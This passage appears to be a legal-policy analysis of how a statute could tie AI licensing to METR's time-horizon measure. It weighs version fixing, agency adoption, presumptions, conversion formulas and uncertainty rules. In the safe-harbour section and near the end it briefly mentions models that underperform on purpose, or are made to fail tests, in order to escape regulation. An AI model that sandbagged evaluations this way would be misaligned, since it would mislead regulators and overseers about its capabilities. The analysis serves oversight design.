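A legislature can do better than either wording of the example clause. It could require an official to approve each new version, treat METR's figure as evidence, have a public body do the measuring, or adjust the threshold when the test changes. All of these options have drawbacks, and the least expensive to run tend to be the easiest to challenge in court.

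### Fix one version

> A developer must hold a licence before deploying an AI system whose 50% time horizon exceeds eight hours, as measured under Time Horizon 1.1 with the correction of 3 March 2026, using the materials in the agency's archive. This section expires after two years.

Like wording A, this clause stays the same when METR revises its method, and it would very probably survive a delegation challenge.

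Building the archive is hard. Even citing the original paper takes care, because Kwa and colleagues first released it as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and later added "Software" to the title. To repeat the test, a laboratory would need all 228 tasks with their scoring programs and human times, the right versions of Inspect and other software, the agent set-up with its time and token limits, the analysis code, and METR's rules for spotting reward hacks. It would also need METR's raw results for a few models that are still publicly downloadable, to check that its copy gives the same results. METR would have to agree to hand over the private tasks. Someone would also have to maintain the archive, since METR reports that its infrastructure breaks and that tasks sometimes need fixing during an evaluation.

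The archived test would still have TH1.1's 16-hour ceiling because its tasks barely distinguish models with longer horizons. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a steepness (β) of about 0.6. At that steepness, a model with a 20-hour horizon should pass about 63% of eight-hour tasks and 44% of 30-hour tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon should pass about 72% and 54%. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the second model would pass about three more of them than the first.

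An eight-hour threshold would still work for a while, because a 40-hour model that TH1.1 puts at 20 hours would need a licence anyway. The problem would come when ordinary models pass eight hours and the legislature wants a higher threshold, which TH1.1 can't support. Something similar happened to American export controls on supercomputers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the rules of the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the government raised it repeatedly until the measure became obsolete and the controls were ineffective for several years. The expiry date in the sample clause would force the legislature to reconsider the threshold, but if it couldn't agree on a replacement in time, there would be no threshold.

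### Let an agency adopt later versions

> A developer must hold a licence before deploying an AI system whose 50% time horizon exceeds the threshold, measured under the version the agency has adopted by regulation. The first version is Time Horizon 1.1 with the correction of 3 March 2026, and the first threshold is eight hours. The agency may adopt a later version, a different measure, or a new threshold if it explains in writing why the change better identifies systems that can carry out long projects without supervision.

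A METR revision has no legal effect under this clause until the agency acts. That meets the federal requirement that a private body remain subordinate to a public one, so the delegation risk is low.

The clause expressly allows the agency to change both the measure and the threshold because courts no longer defer to agencies that fill gaps in a statute. In 2010 the Department of Energy defined "small electric motors" as those from a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above one horsepower were not small. A court deferred to the department and upheld the definition in 2011. Congress had never expressly told the department to define the term, so the same rule would be harder to defend now.

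The main drawback is delay. Ordinary rulemaking with public comment takes several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. A routine METR update would rarely be that urgent.

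A direct final rule is quicker. The agency publishes the finished rule with a start date, and the rule takes effect unless someone files an adverse comment. According to Bremer, the Federal Aviation Administration generally allows 60 days for comments and confirms the rule within 15 days after that. A comment counts as adverse if it explains why the rule would be inappropriate or would not work without a change. Frivolous comments don't count. Under its regulations, the federal pipeline safety agency can use this procedure to adopt the latest edition of an industry standard.

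If an agency had published such a rule for TH1.1 on 1 March 2026 and nobody had objected, it would have confirmed the rule around 15 May, a week after METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. A single adverse comment can send the agency back to ordinary rulemaking, and a company that the new version brought over the threshold would have good reason to file one.

Bremer's proposed statute would largely fix this. Someone who wants an update would file a petition that identifies the changes and explains why they serve the regulation's purpose. The agency could then issue a direct final rule. If it received adverse comments, it could answer them before the rule took effect instead of starting again, unless they showed that the update was contrary to that purpose. For the November update, a petitioner could start from the robustness checks and the appendix on estimating difficulty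 that Kinniment and colleagues published with it. The petitioner would also have to address the weakness, reported by Faisal, that most human times in the new suite are estimates.

Congress has already written short procedures for particular products. When a private body revises its standard for swimming-pool drain covers, the Consumer Product Safety Commission must adopt the revision after 30 days' notice if it finds that doing so is in the public interest. For all-terrain vehicles, the Commission has 120 days to propose an amendment and another 180 to finish it, about ten months in total. The drain-cover timetable would suit METR much better.

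The agency could also make equivalency findings while a rule is pending, as the Coast Guard does for equipment built to newer standards. That works well for life jackets, but a developer subject to a threshold would ask to use the newer METR version only if it gave a lower figure, so the agency would have to apply that version to all developers or none.

### Follow new versions unless the agency objects

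> A new version of METR's method takes effect 180 days after METR notifies the agency of it, unless within 90 days the agency publishes a finding that the version does not identify highly capable systems more accurately. Any later change to the version restarts both periods.

The model for this is the 2008 toy safety law. ASTM must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission when it proposes to revise its toy standard. The revision becomes law after 180 days unless the Commission tells ASTM within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety.

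If METR had notified an agency of TH1.1 on the day it came out, the agency's time to object would have ended on 29 April 2026, nine days before METR warned about readings above 16 hours. Without the last sentence of the sample wording, the agency could not have acted on that warning, and TH1.1 would have taken effect on 28 July. Including that sentence would have let the March correction restart the time to object, so the agency could have considered the May warning, but developers would have waited until the end of August for the new version. METR could also decline to send notices, so the statute should let anyone notify the agency.

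This option requires less work from the agency and lets the law keep up with revisions when officials are busy. Bremer found that agencies consistently lacked the resources to evaluate every revision of every standard they use. But busy agencies are also the most likely to miss a bad revision.

Letting a new version take effect unless an official objects carries more legal risk than requiring approval by regulation. In *Consumers' Research*, the private company's figures needed an agency's approval, and it is doubtful that silence counts as approval. In Pennsylvania, after *Protz*, a lawyer would have to argue that an unused right to object is real oversight. Requiring an official to sign each new version before it takes effect would remove most of this risk with little added burden.

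### Use the figure only as evidence

A legislature could define the systems that need a licence in general terms and use METR's figure to help decide doubtful cases. One way is a rebuttable presumption:

> A developer must hold a licence before deploying an AI system that can complete software projects that would take an expert more than a working day. If METR's most recent published 50% time horizon for the system exceeds eight hours, the system is presumed to meet this description unless the developer shows otherwise.

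The other way is a safe harbour, which protects developers whose systems score low:

> A developer is not liable for deploying without a licence if METR's most recent figure for the system, no more than six months old, was below four hours, unless the developer knew of abilities that the test had missed.

If METR revises its method, the revision changes the evidence under both clauses but does not change the legal duty. The EU AI Act already uses its compute threshold as a rebuttable presumption. Challenging either clause as an improper delegation of power would be difficult because the agency and the courts decide what the figure proves.

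A rebuttable presumption leaves uncertainty about individual systems. A developer could try to rebut it by showing that its model's score depended on a handful of tasks, as METR found for Claude Opus 4.6. The agency would need experts who could judge such arguments, and results might differ between similar models.

The two forms also give developers opposite incentives. Under the presumption alone, a developer is better off if METR never tests its system. The safe harbour gives developers of modest systems a reason to ask for a test, but it also benefits a developer whose model underperforms on purpose. The exception for known abilities would help against this if the agency could obtain the developer's internal test results.

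### Have a public body measure it

> "Time horizon" means the length of task at which a system succeeds in half its attempts, measured by the working time a qualified person new to the project would need. The institute must measure it on tasks representative of paid software work, using the tools and written reasoning available to the system's users. The institute must publish its method and invite comments before changing it.

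If a government institute controls the method, METR's revisions have no legal effect, though the institute could borrow ideas from them. This removes the private delegation problem, but Congress would still have to give the institute a clear purpose and express power to revise the method. A future government could also change the method for political reasons.

The definition needs this much detail because measurements that seem similar can give very different results. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a horizon of 30 minutes for GPT-6 Astra on mathematics when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough range of 8 minutes to an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, for a wider set of tasks under the same restriction. As an agent, the same model can finish week-long tasks, which are about 80 times as long as the 30-minute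 estimate. A statute that mentioned only a "50% time horizon" could mean either figure.

The choice of tasks matters nearly as much. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Some of the gap may come from errors in the extrapolation, or from companies assigning unusually messy work to their models. But OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original suite. An eight-hour threshold based on employees' real assignments would be far more lenient than the same threshold based on METR's tasks.

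The UK institute has some of the skills for this job, since it wrote Inspect and has made its own estimate. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, though OpenAI's June 2026 plan suggests it was not yet ready to run mandatory evaluations. The US government's early access to models is officially voluntary, so the statute would have to give the measuring body a right to test systems before deployment. It would also have to set a deadline for reporting results and provide money to time people doing the tasks.

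### Convert the threshold when the version changes

> When the agency adopts a new version, it must measure a published set of reference systems under the old and new versions. For each system whose old time horizon was between half and twice the threshold, it must divide the new horizon by the old one. The new threshold is the old threshold multiplied by the geometric mean of these ratios.

The aim is to keep the law about as strict as before, much as the fixed spread did when SOFR replaced LIBOR. METR's January 2026 figures show how well this would have worked when METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1.

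| Model | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 1.55 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 1.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 0.65 |

No single factor works at every threshold. Under TH1, GPT-5 was just below a threshold of 140 minutes, and the factor would have to be at least 1.53 to keep it below. Claude Opus 4.5 was just above a threshold of 285 minutes, and the factor would have to be less than 1.13 to keep it above.

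Whether a model needs a licence can also depend on the method of averaging. Suppose the old threshold was 180 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 needs a licence under every conversion in the next table, but GPT-5, at 214 minutes, needs one under only some of them.

| Conversion factor | Factor | New threshold (minutes) | Does GPT-5 need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 180 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of all seven models | 0.96 | 173 | Yes |
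| Median of all seven | 1.11 | 199 | Yes |
| Median of the five stronger models | 1.17 | 211 | Yes |
| Geometric mean of the five stronger models | 1.23 | 221 | No |
| Geometric mean of models near the threshold (sample wording) | 1.30 | 234 | No |

The average of all seven models is particularly misleading. It would lower the threshold even though all five stronger models scored higher under TH1.1, because the two GPT-4 models' scores dropped so much. Those drops may come partly from a range of short tasks that Fithian and Nguyen found to be nearly equal in difficulty, where passing a few more or fewer tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. The sample wording therefore uses only systems near the threshold.

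That leaves three models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and o3. Without GPT-5, the new threshold would be 215 minutes, one minute above GPT-5's score. Some of each ratio is also noise or an effect of the new test software. When METR ran the old tasks on the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. An agency would want at least ten reference systems near the threshold. It should also run both versions with the same curve-fitting code, since the January figures predate the March correction.

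The seven models ranked in the same order under both versions, so an agency that had seen the results could have kept every model's status the same by choosing any new threshold from 214 to just under 320 minutes. But it would then have been choosing which companies to cover. A formula fixed in advance is harder to manipulate, even if it sometimes changes a model's status. Some changes may also be right, because if the new tasks measure ability better, preserving every model's status would also preserve the old test's mistakes.

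The legal risk depends on who adopts the new version. An automatic conversion reduces the effect of a METR revision, but a court could still object that no official approved it, so the formula works best with approval by regulation. The method also requires two evaluations of each reference system, and developers would have to keep old models available. It fails for thresholds above 16 hours because the old version can't supply reliable figures to convert.

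### A rule for uncertain figures

All six versions need a rule for uncertainty. The table applies three possible rules to METR's January estimates and 95% intervals, assuming a threshold of five hours (300 minutes).

| A licence is required if | Claude Opus 4.5: 320 (170 to 729) | GPT-5: 214 (117 to 480) |
|---|---|---|
| The point estimate exceeds 300 | Yes | No |
| The lower bound exceeds 300 | No | No |
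| The upper bound exceeds 300 | Yes | Yes |

The point estimate is the simplest rule, but a small correction to the estimate can change whether a model is covered. METR's March correction could have meant the rule no longer covered Claude Opus 4.5, since lowering its estimate by just over 6% would have been enough.

If the clause uses the lower bound, uncertainty in the measurement counts against the government. A model with an interval proportionally as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's would need a point estimate of about nine hours and 25 minutes before its lower bound passed five hours. The rule also gets weaker as a test saturates and its intervals widen. Claude Opus 4.6 would have needed a licence, but only narrowly, since Cotra gave its lower bound as 5.3 hours.

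Using the upper bound of METR's interval counts uncertainty against developers, and would cover models with point estimates above roughly two hours and 12 minutes. The intervals are wide mainly because METR has too few long tasks, which a developer can't fix. The rule would be a good one if developers could reduce the uncertainty by cooperating with more tests.

A two-step rule would be fairer:

> A developer must notify the agency before deploying a system if the upper bound of the system's 95% interval exceeds the threshold, and must hold a licence if the point estimate exceeds the threshold. The agency may impose a criminal penalty only if the lower bound exceeds the threshold.

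The statute would also have to specify how to calculate the interval. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact, widened the intervals by 14%.

### Corrections, disputes and missing figures

Corrections can follow a faster track than new versions if the statute defines them narrowly:

> A correction is a change that leaves the tasks, human times and test results as they were. A correction that lowers a system's time horizon takes effect at once. A correction that raises it takes effect after 90 days, and the developer is not liable for deploying the system earlier.

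The repair of 3 March 2026 would qualify, but removing a faulty task would not, because it also changes what the test measures. The drawback is that a dangerous system could stay on the market for three months after an error is found, so the agency should be able to shorten the period for safety reasons.

A disputes provision needs to identify the cases in which a few tasks decide the result:

> Within 30 days of a figure's publication, a developer may ask the agency to review it. If removing any one family of tasks would move the system across the threshold, the agency must consider all relevant evidence and give written reasons. If the agency excludes a faulty task, it must recalculate the figure for every system tested on that task.

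TH1.1 has about 80 task families, so a computer could make this check quickly. Recalculating every company's figure would prevent one company from winning an exception for itself, but a competitor might then need a licence because of a dispute it took no part in. Fithian and Nguyen recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that help show whether the measure means what it should. The agency could require these plots in every disputed case.

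The last provision deals with an evaluator that is late, skips a model or stops publishing:

> If a developer has no figure 30 days after requesting a test, or if METR no longer supports the adopted version, the agency must measure the system or appoint another evaluator. Until the developer has a figure, it must hold a provisional licence if it trained the system with more than 10^26 operations.

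Thirty days is enough for METR's usual one or two weeks of testing. The compute rule prevents companies from escaping the law by avoiding measurement, and it uses a number that developers already calculate for California and New York. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a tolerable one for a few months. Before the law takes effect, the government should also sign a contract with METR that gives the government a sealed copy of the private tasks to use if METR withdraws. If METR refuses, the legislature will at least know that it needs a different measure.

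### Speed and democratic control

The main argument for speed is the growth rate. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, they grow tenfold in a year. While an agency spent a year adopting an eight-hour threshold, the best systems could go from eight hours to 80. Specialists also struggle to predict the pace. In mid-January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and by early March Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative. A legislature choosing a number meant to last five years is unlikely to predict any better.

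A new version of METR's method can determine which companies need the government's permission to sell a product, and voters can't remove METR's staff. That is a reason to require public comment on each new version, which lets competitors, customers and people worried about AI point out problems that METR did not consider. A rule that has gone through the full procedure is also more likely to survive a lawsuit, and a quick rule saves no time if a court strikes it down a year later.

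Some delay also does less harm than the growth rate suggests. An old test with a low threshold still identifies the strongest systems, as TH1.1 would with an eight-hour threshold. Waiting mainly means that too many weaker systems also need licences, which is expensive for their developers but not obviously dangerous. The argument for acting quickly is stronger when the old test no longer works at all, because developers have trained their systems for it or learned how to make them fail it.

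A legislature could let the agency adopt a new version of the test provisionally for nine months, with a threshold anywhere between four and 24 hours. The change would lapse unless the agency confirmed it after public comment. Elected representatives would set the limits, and the agency could respond within weeks. If the change lapsed, the old test would return, and some developers' legal status would have changed twice in a year without any change to their models.
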